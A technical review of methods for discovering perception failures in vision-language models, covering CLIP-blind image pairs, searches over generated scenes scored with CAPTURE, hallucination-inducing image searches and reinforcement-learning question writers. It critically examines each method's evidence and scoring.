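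The encoder's confusions can be narrower than the categories in these headings. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested searches for synthetic shapes with the colour held fixed. CLIP mostly confused a few pairs of shapes, especially pentagons with hexagons.

### Adding a second encoder

If CLIP loses the detail and DINOv2 keeps it, giving the language decoder both sets of features should help. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tests two ways to do this. One mixes the features before they reach the connecting layer:

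$$F=\alpha F_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\alpha)F_{\text{DINOv2}}$$

With 75% DINOv2 features, the original LLaVA's MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. CLIP's features are easier to connect to language because CLIP learned them from text.

The other method keeps the two sets of vectors separate and alternates them in the decoder's input sequence. This raised the original LLaVA's score to 16.7% without harming its instruction following. LLaVA-1.5 gained much less, rising from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150. Raising the original LLaVA's image resolution hardly helped.

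The improvement from adding DINOv2 supports the idea that CLIP's encoder is at fault, but the test favours DINOv2 because it helped to choose the pairs, which are therefore ones it can separate. This is less of a concern because MAE and MoCo v3, two other encoders trained on images alone, gave similar improvements. Still, an extra encoder might help because its features are easier to use, even if CLIP's features already contain the necessary information.

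The team also compared CLIP's accuracy on the nine patterns with that of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use a CLIP encoder. The correlation was above 0.7 for each. This is consistent with the two models inheriting CLIP's weaknesses, but with only nine points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. The correlation could also arise if counting and orientation are harder than colour for every kind of model.

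### What later models score

Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave the MMVP questions to 11 newer VLMs in *AMVICC*. Llama 3.2 90B got an average of 84.2% of pairs right across the nine patterns, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o, 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 39.7% for Grok 4. On individual questions, Llama got 91.9% right, not far below the human score of 95.7%.

The next table shows these results beside the earlier ones for CLIP-type models. The columns come from related but different tests, so they are more useful for seeing which patterns remain hard than for measuring progress. The means in the last column are calculated from the individual models' scores.

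| Visual pattern | Best of ten CLIP-type models on MMVP-VLM | Mean of 11 newer VLMs on MMVP |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of specific features | 26.7% | 80% |
| Colour and appearance | 66.7% | 75% |
| Structural characteristics | 46.7% | 69% |
| Text | 26.7% | 68% |
| State and condition | 73.3% | 63% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 53.3% | 59% |
| Quantity and count | 40.0% | 56% |
| Orientation and direction | 26.7% | 55% |
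| Position and relation | 33.3% | 52% |

Llama 3.2 did best, which is odd because it is one of the older models. MMVP's questions have been public since January 2024, and some models may have seen them in training, which Basappa and colleagues don't test. Grok 4's low score is also hard to interpret. Its results imply that it got both questions wrong on eight of the 15 orientation pairs. A model that can't tell two images apart would give the same answer for both and get one right. Grok 4 more likely mixed up left and right, or gave answers that the grader, GPT-4, couldn't use. Newer versions have since replaced most of the 11 models.

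### Do similar embeddings make a model blind?

The argument from CLIP-blind pairs to the failures of VLMs goes roughly like this:

1. The two images differ in content, so a good encoder would give them dissimilar embeddings.
2. A cosine similarity above 0.95 leaves too little difference between the embeddings to be useful.
3. The language decoder knows each image only through its embedding.
4. Therefore a VLM built on this encoder can't tell the images apart.

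High similarity between two different images is a mistake only if the task depends on the difference. Two photographs of a dog that differ only in which way it faces have nearly everything in common, and someone searching for pictures of dogs would want them close together. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that in image classification, two images with different labels may share enough other content to justify a high similarity.

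A similarity of 0.95 also indicates less likeness than it seems to. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) shows that CLIP's embeddings lie on shells that are not centred at the origin. All image embeddings therefore share a component, which raises the similarity of any two. As an invented example, $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Subtracting the shared part, $(3,0,0)$, from both leaves vectors with a similarity of 0.

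Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, give another example with the vectors $(10,11,12)$ and $(12,11,10)$, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.989 even though their entries are in opposite order. Subtracting the last entry from the first gives −2 for the first vector and 2 for the second, so a single subtraction separates them.

Even CLIP, which uses nothing but cosine similarity, has some room to work with. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the embeddings of two images and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those of their captions, all scaled to length 1. CLIP matches both images correctly when

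$$u_1\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad u_2\cdot(t_1-t_2)<0$$

If the images have a similarity of 0.95, the distance between $u_1$ and $u_2$ is $\sqrt{2-2(0.95)}\approx0.32$. Their similarities to the same caption could therefore differ by up to 0.32, whereas a gap of 0.05 between two captions can be enough to decide which one CLIP chooses. CLIP's success depends on whether the captions differ along the same direction as the images. If "left" and "right" move the text embedding in a direction unrelated to the one in which the images differ, CLIP fails even though both encoders produce different embeddings for the two cases.

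The premise about the decoder is wrong for LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues point out that the similarities behind MMVP are measured between CLIP's single summary vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors instead, and these can differ a good deal even when the summary vectors are almost identical.

To test the conclusion directly, Li and colleagues used What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs in which little changes except the positions of two household objects. In one half of the set, CLIP's image embeddings for the left and right versions have an average similarity above 0.99. CLIP matched both images to their correct captions in only 1.9% of these pairs, and its scores imply that it chose the same caption for both images about 94% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen image encoder, got 98.1% of the pairs right, so the encoder's output did contain the information about left and right.

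Similarity was also a poor predictor of which pairs CLIP would get wrong. CLIP did best on the on/under pairs, whose images had an average similarity of about 0.97. It got only 7.8% of the front/behind pairs right, even though their similarity was lower, about 0.90.

Li and colleagues then tried to find out why LLaVA-1.5 did so much better. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data left it around chance, and a stronger text encoder didn't close the gap either. They next turned LLaVA-1.5 itself into a CLIP-like model that reduces an image to one embedding and compares it with captions by cosine similarity. When this model received the question along with the image, it matched 95.1% of the left/right pairs in one half of What'sUp and 100% in the other. Without the question, it matched 0% and 2.0%. A single embedding can therefore record left and right if the model receives the question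 when it makes the embedding. Even with the question, though, the model matched only 22.5% of the front/behind pairs.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the rest of the system, as other VLMs with the same frozen encoder show. On the front/behind pairs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 97.1%, LLaMA-3-V-8B 41.2% and Phi-3-V-3.8B 13.7%. LLaVA-1.5's score shows that the encoder's output contains the answer, so most of the other two models' errors must arise after the encoder. Li and colleagues chose the question wording that worked best for each model and found that LLaVA-1.5 was sensitive to it, so the size of the gaps may partly reflect the wording.

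What'sUp is an easy set of photographs, however, and LLaVA-1.5 still scored only about 25% on MMVP. Li and colleagues found signs that it was underusing the image there too. They tried a decoding method called M3ID, which compares the scores the model gives to each possible next word piece with the image ($\ell_c$) and without it ($\ell_u$). Unless the model is already confident, M3ID replaces $\ell_c$ with

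$$\ell_c+\left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right)(\ell_c-\ell_u)$$

where $t$ is the position in the answer and $\lambda$ is a chosen constant. This favours words that the image makes more likely, and does so more strongly as the answer gets longer. It raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP accuracy by about 6 points with no change to the encoder, at least as much as adding DINOv2 had. When Li and colleagues gave credit for smaller differences between a model's outputs for the two images, CLIP scored 14.0 points above chance and LLaVA-1.5 23.3 points. The images had changed the outputs in the right direction, but often not by enough to change the answer.

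This evidence comes from a single encoder and doesn't show that it keeps every detail. Crowded scenes may be harder than two objects on a table. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects an image contains, the further its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the embedding is about as close to those labels as the embedding of random noise. This result again concerns the single summary vector. Testing whether the patch vectors also lose the objects requires probes trained on those vectors.

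## Searching scene descriptions with generated images

A search for look-alike images can only find failures in pictures that already exist, and it tests the encoder's embeddings, not the full model's answers. Text-to-image models, which draw an image from a written description, remove both limits. A researcher can order any scene, show the drawing to the model under test (the target model) and score its answer. Repeated automatically, this becomes a loop:

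1. Write a description, such as "a dog in a raincoat on a foggy beach".
2. Have a text-to-image model draw it.
3. Give the image to the target model with a question or a request for a caption.
4. Score the answer.
5. Change the description, keeping features that went with low scores, and repeat.

The search edits descriptions rather than pixels, so anything it finds is already expressed in words. If descriptions that mention fog keep producing errors, fog is a candidate for a semantic failure. The search also needs no access to the internals of the image generator or the vision-language model, so it works on commercial systems. Its weakness is that the generated image may not show what the description asks for, and then a correct answer can look like an error.

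### Forerunners built for image classifiers

In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a captioning model describes a real photograph, a language model changes one thing in the caption, and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match. The language model can change the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (for example, from a photograph to a painting). A filter rejects edits that touch the labelled object, so the right answer should stay the same. In one example, replacing the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers stopped a classifier from recognising the sled.

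The test used 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise from context. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.86% on the original photographs to 74.01% on the edited ones, and CLIP's fell from 56.25% to 48.27%. Background changes had the largest effect. When Prabhu and colleagues redrew the photographs without editing the captions, ResNet-50 again scored 79.86% and CLIP scored 55.90%. Redrawing alone therefore barely affected accuracy, so the drop must come from the edits.

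Some of the edits were faulty. Fifteen people looked at a sample of 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. One edit had turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". If 5% of all the edited images had lost their labelled object and ResNet-50 got every one of those wrong, those errors would account for about 4 of the 5.85 points it lost. The text-to-image model also made unrequested changes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", it made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender, so an error on that picture can't be attributed to the word "lifeguard" alone.

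*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, the source of the LangAdv pictures, does without a starting photograph and searches over words. Its descriptions follow a template with slots for an animal's number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The search begins with 20 random descriptions of each animal. Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model, draws them, and a classifier labels the drawings. The fitness of a description $p$ is

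$$F(p)=\mathrm{ASR}(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{SEM}(p)$$

ASR is the share of the description's images that the classifier gets wrong. SEM is the CLIP similarity between the images and a text such as "a photo of a cat", and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Descriptions with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. A child description takes each word from one of its two parents, and each word has a 1% chance of changing at random. After eight generations, the classifier, ResNet-101, misclassified 84.7% of the images, compared with 36.5% for randomly chosen words and 4.1% for plain requests such as "generate an image of dog".

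Ten volunteers rated how clearly the successful images showed the intended animal, and the average rating was 8.1 out of 10 with the SEM term and 3.3 without it. A search that rewards only errors will drift towards images that barely show the animal, and misclassifying those isn't a fault in the classifier.

Among the most successful descriptions, 61.0% used "green" as the colour, 53.3% used "stretching" as the gesture and 46.3% used "foggy" as the weather. To test whether such words also predict errors on real photographs, the researchers collected 50 photographs from Google with searches such as "A horse in a foggy day", and 50 more with random words from the template. ResNet-101 misclassified 42.0% of the first group and 14.0% of the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference of 28 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 45). But the test pools several words, so it doesn't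 show the effect of fog alone. Some of the photographs may also be hard for people to classify.

### Blind Spot Navigation

In May 2025, Pan and colleagues brought this approach to VLMs with a method they called Blind Spot Navigation. They considered a fixed list of words too narrow for such broadly trained models, so a language model, GPT-4o, writes and rewrites whole descriptions. The search looks for

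$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\;\mathrm{Eval}\big(M(G(s),\,t_{\text{in}}),\,T\big)$$

where $s$ is a description, $G$ is the text-to-image model, $T$ is the task, and $M$ and $t_{\text{in}}$ are the target model and its text input, as before. Eval is higher when the model does worse. In practice, the fitness of a description $C$ is the negative of a quality score $S$:

$$\mathrm{Fitness}(C)=-S\big(C,\;M(G(C),\,t_{\text{in}})\big)$$

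The quality score compares the model's answer with the description $C$. It never looks at the image.

The search has three operators, each of which is a prompt to a language model:

- **Initialisation** produces the starting descriptions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 1,150 of them, divided almost evenly between people, animals, objects and environments.
- **Crossover** shows GPT-4o two parent descriptions and asks for new ones whose content differs from all the existing ones.
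- **Mutation** asks GPT-4o to alter one description in a suggested direction.

In the earlier word search, crossover swaps words between parents. Here GPT-4o selects what to take from each parent, so the results also reflect its writing tendencies.

The text-to-image model FLUX 1.1 pro draws every description. The search runs for six generations in five parallel populations, which shrink from 20 descriptions each to 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5, leaving 25 descriptions in total. One run takes 1,650 model queries and about 15 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

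### The CAPTURE score

Pan and colleagues score answers with CAPTURE, a metric designed for long captions in *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024). A parser extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the model's caption and a reference caption, and a filter removes nouns such as "foreground" that don't stand for a visible thing. Two elements match if they are the same word or synonyms. Each unmatched element gets partial credit based on how similar its embedding is to that of the nearest unmatched element in the other caption.

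Precision $P$ is the share of the model's elements that match the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's elements that match the model's caption. CAPTURE combines the two for each kind of element and then takes a weighted average:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \mathrm{CAPTURE}=\frac{5F_{\text{obj}}+5F_{\text{attr}}+2F_{\text{rel}}}{12}$$

In an invented example, the reference is "a brown dog lies on a red sofa beside a lamp" and the caption is "a brown dog on a couch". Both of the caption's objects match, but it leaves out the lamp, so $P=1$, $R=2/3$ and $F_{\text{obj}}=0.80$. It gives one of the two colours, so $F_{\text{attr}}=0.67$. If the relations score 0.60, the total is about 0.71. The caption contains no mistakes, so it loses almost 30% of the marks through omissions alone.

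A score of 0.5 is therefore ordinary. On everyday images, Dong and colleagues measured about 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and at most 0.66 for any of the 12 open models they tested. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a precision of 65% and a recall of 44%, so it lost more marks for leaving things out than for getting them wrong.

Pan and colleagues print the formula for $F_1$ without the factor of 2. Without it, no score could exceed 0.5, but three of their models average slightly more than that on random descriptions, so the omission is probably a misprint.

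For visual question answering, they wrote some general questions about the subject and its surroundings, and a language model used the description to write more questions, along with their answers. They scored the target model's answers in a similar way.

### What the search found

The table gives the captioning scores. The "Random" column covers the starting descriptions, which stand in for ordinary scenes. The next two columns cover earlier methods that Pan and colleagues adapted to VLMs.

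| Target model | Random | LANCE | Word search | Blind Spot Navigation | Most frequent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4911 | 0.2879 | 0.3720 | 0.1109 | palace, skyscraper, cyberpunk |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.4882 | 0.2873 | 0.3352 | 0.1206 | robot, cyberpunk, chip |
| InternVL2 | 0.5036 | 0.2608 | 0.3509 | 0.1885 | forest, tree, mountain |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.5113 | 0.3190 | 0.3783 | 0.1041 | underwater, jellyfish, mermaid |
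| Molmo | 0.4879 | 0.2821 | 0.3500 | 0.0915 | lightning, sky, cloud |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.4779 | 0.2339 | 0.3634 | 0.0910 | wizard, castle, fantasy |
| GPT-4o | 0.5115 | 0.3316 | 0.3840 | 0.2233 | monk, Zen master, scripture |

For LLaVA-1.5, the relative drop is

$$\frac{0.4911-0.1109}{0.4911}\approx0.77$$

or 77%. The average over the seven models is 73%, and it is also 73% for question answering. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

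The concepts are the words that appeared most often in the final descriptions from several runs. Pan and colleagues interpret them as the models' blind spots, for example robots and cyberpunk scenes for LLaVA-NeXT and underwater scenes for Qwen2-VL. But a small population of related descriptions will grow more alike over time even if the scores guiding it are random, just as a small island population can lose genetic variety without natural selection. A word can therefore be common in the final descriptions without having caused the low scores. InternVL2's list is a reason for caution because it includes forests, trees and mountains, which are among the most common things in photographs. It would be better evidence if independent runs produced the same words, though GPT-4o's biases could also cause this.

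### Did the models fail, or the scoring?

The final scores are surprisingly low. Suppose a description mentions ten objects, and a model's caption names two of them correctly and nothing else. The object part has $P=1$ and $R=0.2$, which gives $F_{\text{obj}}=0.33$ and a CAPTURE score of 0.14. LLaVA-1.5 averages only 0.11. One of its final pictures was meant to show skyscrapers above a busy New York harbour on a cloudy day. It's hard to believe that a model that describes ordinary photographs tolerably well would recognise almost nothing in such scenes, so the low scores may be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

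The most obvious problem is that the scoring compares answers with the description, not with the image itself. If the description specifies seven jellyfish but FLUX draws nine, a target model that correctly answers "nine" loses credit.

Text-to-image models make many such errors. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* showed how often they get numbers and negations wrong, and *FineGRAIN* (2025) sorts their errors into 27 types, including misspelt text and impossible physics. Having another VLM check the generated images would help only partly, because three large VLMs that *FineGRAIN* tested as judges averaged between 74% and 77% accuracy.

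The final descriptions printed by Pan and colleagues contain many details of this kind, such as seven golden jellyfish and twelve cardinals on bare branches. One description of a Zen master includes the faint sound of distant temple bells, which no picture can show. A caption that omits the bells is correct, but its recall may be lower as a result.

Such details also occur in the starting descriptions, and they probably help to explain why ordinary scenes score only about 0.5. But the search selects for low scores from any cause. A description that FLUX draws badly, that mentions sounds or that the parser misreads has the same advantage as one showing something the target model can't recognise. The adapted version of LANCE has a similar problem, because a failed edit leaves the new description attached to the old picture.

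CAPTURE adds errors of its own. On 100 images with human ratings, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between its scores and people's judgements of caption quality. The other automatic measures they tried did worse, and GPT-4 reached 0.52. Still, CAPTURE's score accounts for only about 22% of the variation in people's ratings. *Painting with Words* (2025) found a correlation of 0.35 on a different set of captions, and *CapProbe* (2026) criticises this style of scoring as shallow keyword matching. A measure good enough for ranking models on ordinary images can be a poor target for a search, because the search looks for the cases where the score is lowest, whether or not people would agree with it.

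### What the transfer table suggests

Pan and colleagues also tested every model on the descriptions found for every other model. This table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Model used in the search | GPT-4o's captioning score | GPT-4o's question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.1757 | 0.2131 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.1938 | 0.2000 |
| InternVL2 | 0.1806 | 0.1476 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.1633 | 0.1739 |
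| Molmo | 0.1667 | 0.1066 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.1899 | 0.1945 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2192 | 0.2457 |

GPT-4o scores lower on the descriptions found by searching for any other model's failures than on those found by searching for its own. If the search had found weaknesses particular to GPT-4o, we would expect it to score lowest on its own descriptions.

Across the captioning table, the seven models average 0.496 on random descriptions, 0.131 on the descriptions found for them and 0.152 on those found for the other six. Descriptions found for other models therefore produce a drop about 94% as large as those found for the model itself. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each model fails on different content, such as palaces for one and jellyfish for another.

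Pan and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar internal features in different VLMs, which would give them shared weaknesses. This is possible, and the search on GPT-4o may have missed some of the weaknesses GPT-4o shares with the other models. The descriptions may instead score badly for any model because they are hard to draw, contain things no picture can show, or don't suit the scoring. This second explanation is an inference, as nobody has tested the two against each other. But it would produce the same pattern of transfer, and it would also explain why the strongest model's score falls so far.

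Two of the paper's tests count against the idea that drawing errors are to blame. In one, people rated how well the images matched their descriptions, using samples of 50 from the first, third and fifth generations of the search. The average was 4.0 out of 5 each time. If the search had increasingly favoured descriptions that FLUX draws badly, this rating should have fallen. However, the rating covers the whole image, while CAPTURE checks each phrase separately. An image can earn a 4 for showing golden jellyfish in sunlit water even if there are nine of them instead of seven. The raters also weren't asked whether the target models' answers were right.

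In the other test, Pan and colleagues replaced FLUX with DALL·E 3 and with Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the scores hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5, for example, averaged 0.1075 with FLUX, 0.1079 with DALL·E 3 and 0.1077 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. This makes a fault specific to FLUX unlikely. The test can't rule out errors that all three text-to-image models make, and it doesn't address the problems with inaudible bells or the parser, which are the same whichever model generates the image. If anything, scores this similar suggest that image quality matters less than what the descriptions contain and how they are scored.

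### Controls that would settle it

The easiest control is to have people caption the final images and answer the same questions, then score their responses against the descriptions with CAPTURE, as for the models. If people scored 0.5 and the models 0.1, the models would clearly be failing. If people also scored close to 0.1, the problem would be in the descriptions, the drawings or the metric.

A second control would replace the answer key with people's written accounts of what each image actually shows, then rescore the models' existing answers. Any increase in the scores would measure how much of the drop came from treating the scene description as the truth. Basappa and colleagues take a step in this direction in their work on generated images. They have people judge whether each image shows the intended concept before giving the images to VLMs with the original questions.

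The search selected the final images, so researchers would still have to confirm any failure on new ones, such as photographs of jellyfish and of other sea animals in similar water. The photograph test in the 2024 word search was a small check of this kind on a classifier.

### Searches that check for real failures

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, used generated images as a starting point and ended with real photographs. They looked for cases in which a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether it can see an object that isn't there. Their method adjusts the input $C$ of an image generator $q$ to solve

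$$\min_{C}\;-\log p_{\text{VLM}}\big(\text{Yes}\mid q(C)\big)-\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\big)$$

The first term rewards images that make the VLM answer "yes". The second penalises images in which a separate object detector finds the object, so the search can't succeed just by generating images of the object.

The method then uses each generated image to search a web collection of billions of photographs for similar ones. It keeps those on which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector finds nothing, fetches more like them, and checks whether the error recurs. For three VLMs and 380 kinds of object, this produced more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. One version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet.

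These clusters are much better candidates for semantic failures, since each contains many different photographs of similar content. Augustin and colleagues also checked by hand 3,800 of the images found for PaliGemma, another of the models. The object was present in 5.2% and its presence was ambiguous in 7.8%, so most of the errors were real. However, the clusters include only images that caused an error, so their size doesn't give an error rate. The errors also depended on how the question was worded. PaliGemma answered "yes" for only 31% of the images found for it when the question resembled one from its training.

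Swapping parts of a model and testing it on the same images gives some evidence about where the errors come from. One set of images, found for PaliGemma with text queries alone, was tested on two versions of LLaVA-NeXT with the same encoder. The images fooled the version with Vicuna as its language decoder 49% of the time and the version with Llama 26% of the time. In another family of models, with the decoder held fixed, the images fooled a version with a CLIP encoder 60% of the time on average and one with a SigLIP encoder 43%. Both parts seem to matter, although some of the gap reflects a general tendency to answer "yes", since the models that made fewer false reports also recognised fewer objects that were present.

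Fine-tuning PaliGemma on images from the search raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 68.0% on a separate set of photographs that people had checked. It became slightly less accurate on POPE, an older test of the same kind, and slightly worse at captioning.

*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a later method, changes a real photograph so that a VLM reports an object that is not there. It adjusts the photograph's CLIP embedding until the target model is likely to answer "yes", while penalising similarity to the object's name and distance from the original embedding. A text-to-image model then redraws the photograph from the new embedding, and a detector rejects any result that contains the object. The method succeeded on 28% to 32% of the photographs for three open models. Images made to fool Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time, whereas people agreed that the object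 was absent in 89% of their responses.

Human misreading can't explain a gap that large. But Yazdan Parast and colleagues search over embeddings rather than words, so their method doesn't identify what the successful images have in common. In one example, the stem of a banana comes to look a little like the edge of a knife. As with TRAP, someone would still have to identify such cues and test them in new images.

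No published search of this kind appears to cover the leading models of 2026. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) uses a related loop to find the weaknesses of a small model meant for phones and similar devices. A larger teacher model sees the source image and grades the answers. This avoids using a description as the answer key, but the result then depends on how well the teacher reads the image. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) searches over questions instead of scenes. It also uses a VLM as its judge, so the search can select questions that the judge grades wrongly.

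## Searching for questions a model answers wrongly

When a search uses generated scenes, an error in drawing the scene can be mistaken for an error by the model being tested. Using real photographs avoids this. The search keeps the photograph fixed and varies which detail to ask about, such as the number of chairs or the brand of a television. But a person or another model still has to check whether each question is fair and each answer is right.

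### Questions written by people

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, paid online workers to search by hand for questions that a model answers wrongly. Each worker saw a photograph and typed questions about it to a leading model of the time, trying to get a wrong answer. Two other workers then judged whether the model was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third settled disagreements.

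The workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed that the model had answered 33,074 of them (43.71%) wrongly. The checkers confirmed 28,522 of these failures (37.69% of all questions) and did not confirm the other 14% or so of the claims. Workers needed about five attempts and four minutes to find each confirmed failure. One question asked for the brand of a television, which was an LG, but three other models answered Sony or Samsung.

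People scored 91.2% on the confirmed test questions, so the questions were fair. The model the workers had been trying to fool scored 10.3%. Another model of the same design, trained from a different random start, scored 26.6%, compared with about 71% on ordinary questions. Some of the failures were therefore probably specific to the model the workers targeted, but most were not. The models are long out of date, but later automated searches also have to deal with false claims of failure and with failures specific to the model used in the search.

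### Questions written by a prompted model

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ConMe*, handed the writing to GPT-4V, then a leading VLM. Their procedure works like this:

1. GPT-4V and four weaker VLMs each describe a photograph.
2. GPT-4V reads all the descriptions and writes questions about details the weaker models missed, each with a right answer and some wrong ones.
3. The weaker models answer, and GPT-4V uses their answers to write harder questions.
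4. The procedure discards every question that all four weaker models get right.

It produced 24,347 two-choice questions from 919 photographs. The four weaker models had scored between 82.5% and 91.4% on SugarCrepe, the earlier test of attributes and relations, but only 53.6% to 58.5% on these questions, where guessing gives 50%.

Most of that drop came from the last step. On questions about attributes, LLaVA-1.6 scored 82.2% in the first round and 79.2% in the second, after GPT-4V tried to write harder questions. Discarding the questions that every filtering model got right then lowered LLaVA-1.6's score to 57.9%. Two models that were not used for filtering are a fairer test, and they scored 12.3 and 15.4 points lower than on SugarCrepe. GPT-4V's score fell 11.2 points on its own questions.

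When Huang and colleagues checked questions by hand, they found errors in about 20%. The errors hardly affected average scores. Seven models averaged 65.3% on the whole set and 64.8% on 1,000 questions that had passed the check. But a researcher reading through the list to learn what a model gets wrong would still find that about one question in five is faulty.

### Training a model to ask

GPT-4V's own parameters never changed in that procedure, so it couldn't get better at finding a particular model's errors. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues train the question writer by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more probable. The system has three parts, all of them VLMs:

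- The questioner receives a photograph and writes questions about it, usually two. It writes them one after another, so the second can avoid repeating the first. Only this model learns.
- The answerer is the target model. It answers the questions, and its parameters stay fixed.
- The verifier sees the photograph, the questions and the answers. It writes out its reasoning and decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct.

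A valid question has to be grammatical, ask one self-contained thing, need the image and have a single clear answer. The reward for a question $Q$ is

$$R_Q=\lambda_{\text{scale}}\,(\delta_{\text{emb}}+\delta_{\text{ifreq}})\,V_Q\,(1-C_Q)-\lambda_{\text{penalty}}\,(1-V_Q)$$

$V_Q$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the question and 0 otherwise. $C_Q$ is 1 if the verifier marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore positive only if the question is valid and the answer is wrong. It is zero if the question is valid and the answer is correct, and an invalid question receives a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{penalty}}$.

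The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. The first compares the question's embedding $e(q)$ with those of questions about the same image that the target has already answered wrongly, a set called $\mathcal{H}_I$:

$$\delta_{\text{emb}}=1-\max_{q'\in\mathcal{H}_I}\cos\big(e(q),e(q')\big)$$

The second counts how often the question's opening has occurred across all images:

$$\delta_{\text{ifreq}}=\frac{1}{1+\text{count of the opening}}$$

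The opening is normally the first two word pieces, such as "How many". In an invented example, the model answers "How many chairs face the window?" wrongly, the most similar earlier question has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, and nine earlier questions began with "How many". The similarity term is 0.4 and the opening term is 0.1, so the reward is 0.5 with both $\lambda$ values set to 1. If no earlier question had used the same opening, the reward would have been 1.4.

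For each update, the questioner writes a group of alternative outputs, and the training method scores each against the others:

$$\hat A_g=\frac{R_g-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Outputs with a positive $\hat A_g$ become more probable, and the rest become less probable. A penalty also keeps the questioner from moving too far from the original model.

### What the trained questioner found

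Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs chosen at random from the COCO training set. In the main experiment, the questioner and the target both started as Qwen2.5-VL with three billion parameters, and the verifier was the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking. Gemini 3 Flash graded the final results.

They also grouped the questions by the skills needed to answer them. A VLM listed the skills for each valid question, and a clustering program merged similar skills across all methods. A language model then named the clusters and sorted them into broader families. A skill counted for a method only if it appeared in more than 20 of that method's questions.

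The table compares reinforcement learning with four other ways of producing questions, and with a version that first fine-tunes the questioner on questions from existing tests of VLM failures. "Expert iteration" means five rounds of writing questions, keeping those the verifier counts as failures, and fine-tuning on them. Semantic variety measures how much the questions differ in meaning, and variety of openings measures how evenly the questions are spread across different two-word openings.

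| Method | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Semantic variety | Variety of openings | Skills covered | Skills per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 83.73% | 32.20% | 56.27 | 0.30 | 109 | 3.06 |
| Fine-tuning on existing tests | 83.86% | 37.02% | 43.80 | 0.23 | 99 | 3.13 |
| Expert iteration | 88.37% | 38.36% | 53.42 | 0.19 | 103 | 3.10 |
| ConMe's procedure | 76.63% | 39.89% | 61.78 | 0.30 | 107 | 3.15 |
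| Reinforcement learning | 83.44% | 47.58% | 64.96 | 0.53 | 126 | 3.30 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.70% | 50.73% | 85.41 | 0.57 | 109 | 3.27 |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives the yield. Per 1,000 questions written, the untrained questioner produces about 270 apparent failures, ConMe's procedure 306, reinforcement learning 397 and the combined method 440. The paper's conclusion instead reports that reinforcement learning found 16% more failures than the best baseline (126 against 109), but those numbers count the skills covered by valid questions, including questions that the target answered correctly. The combined method produced the most apparent failures but covered no more skills than the untrained questioner.

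The share of wrong answers depends heavily on the reward. Removing both variety terms from it raised the share to 66.70%, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many", and covered only 108 skills. As with ImageNet-A, these percentages don't estimate the target's error rate on ordinary questions.

Stronger targets gave fewer wrong answers. When the same small questioner was trained against each target, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered 44.55% of questions wrongly, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 29.37% wrongly. A larger questioner raised Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate to 38.97%. On questions that required noticing fine differences, the error rate fell from 58.2% for the smallest model to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest target, but on recognising signs it fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%. All three targets are small, so these results are weak evidence about the leading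 models of 2026.

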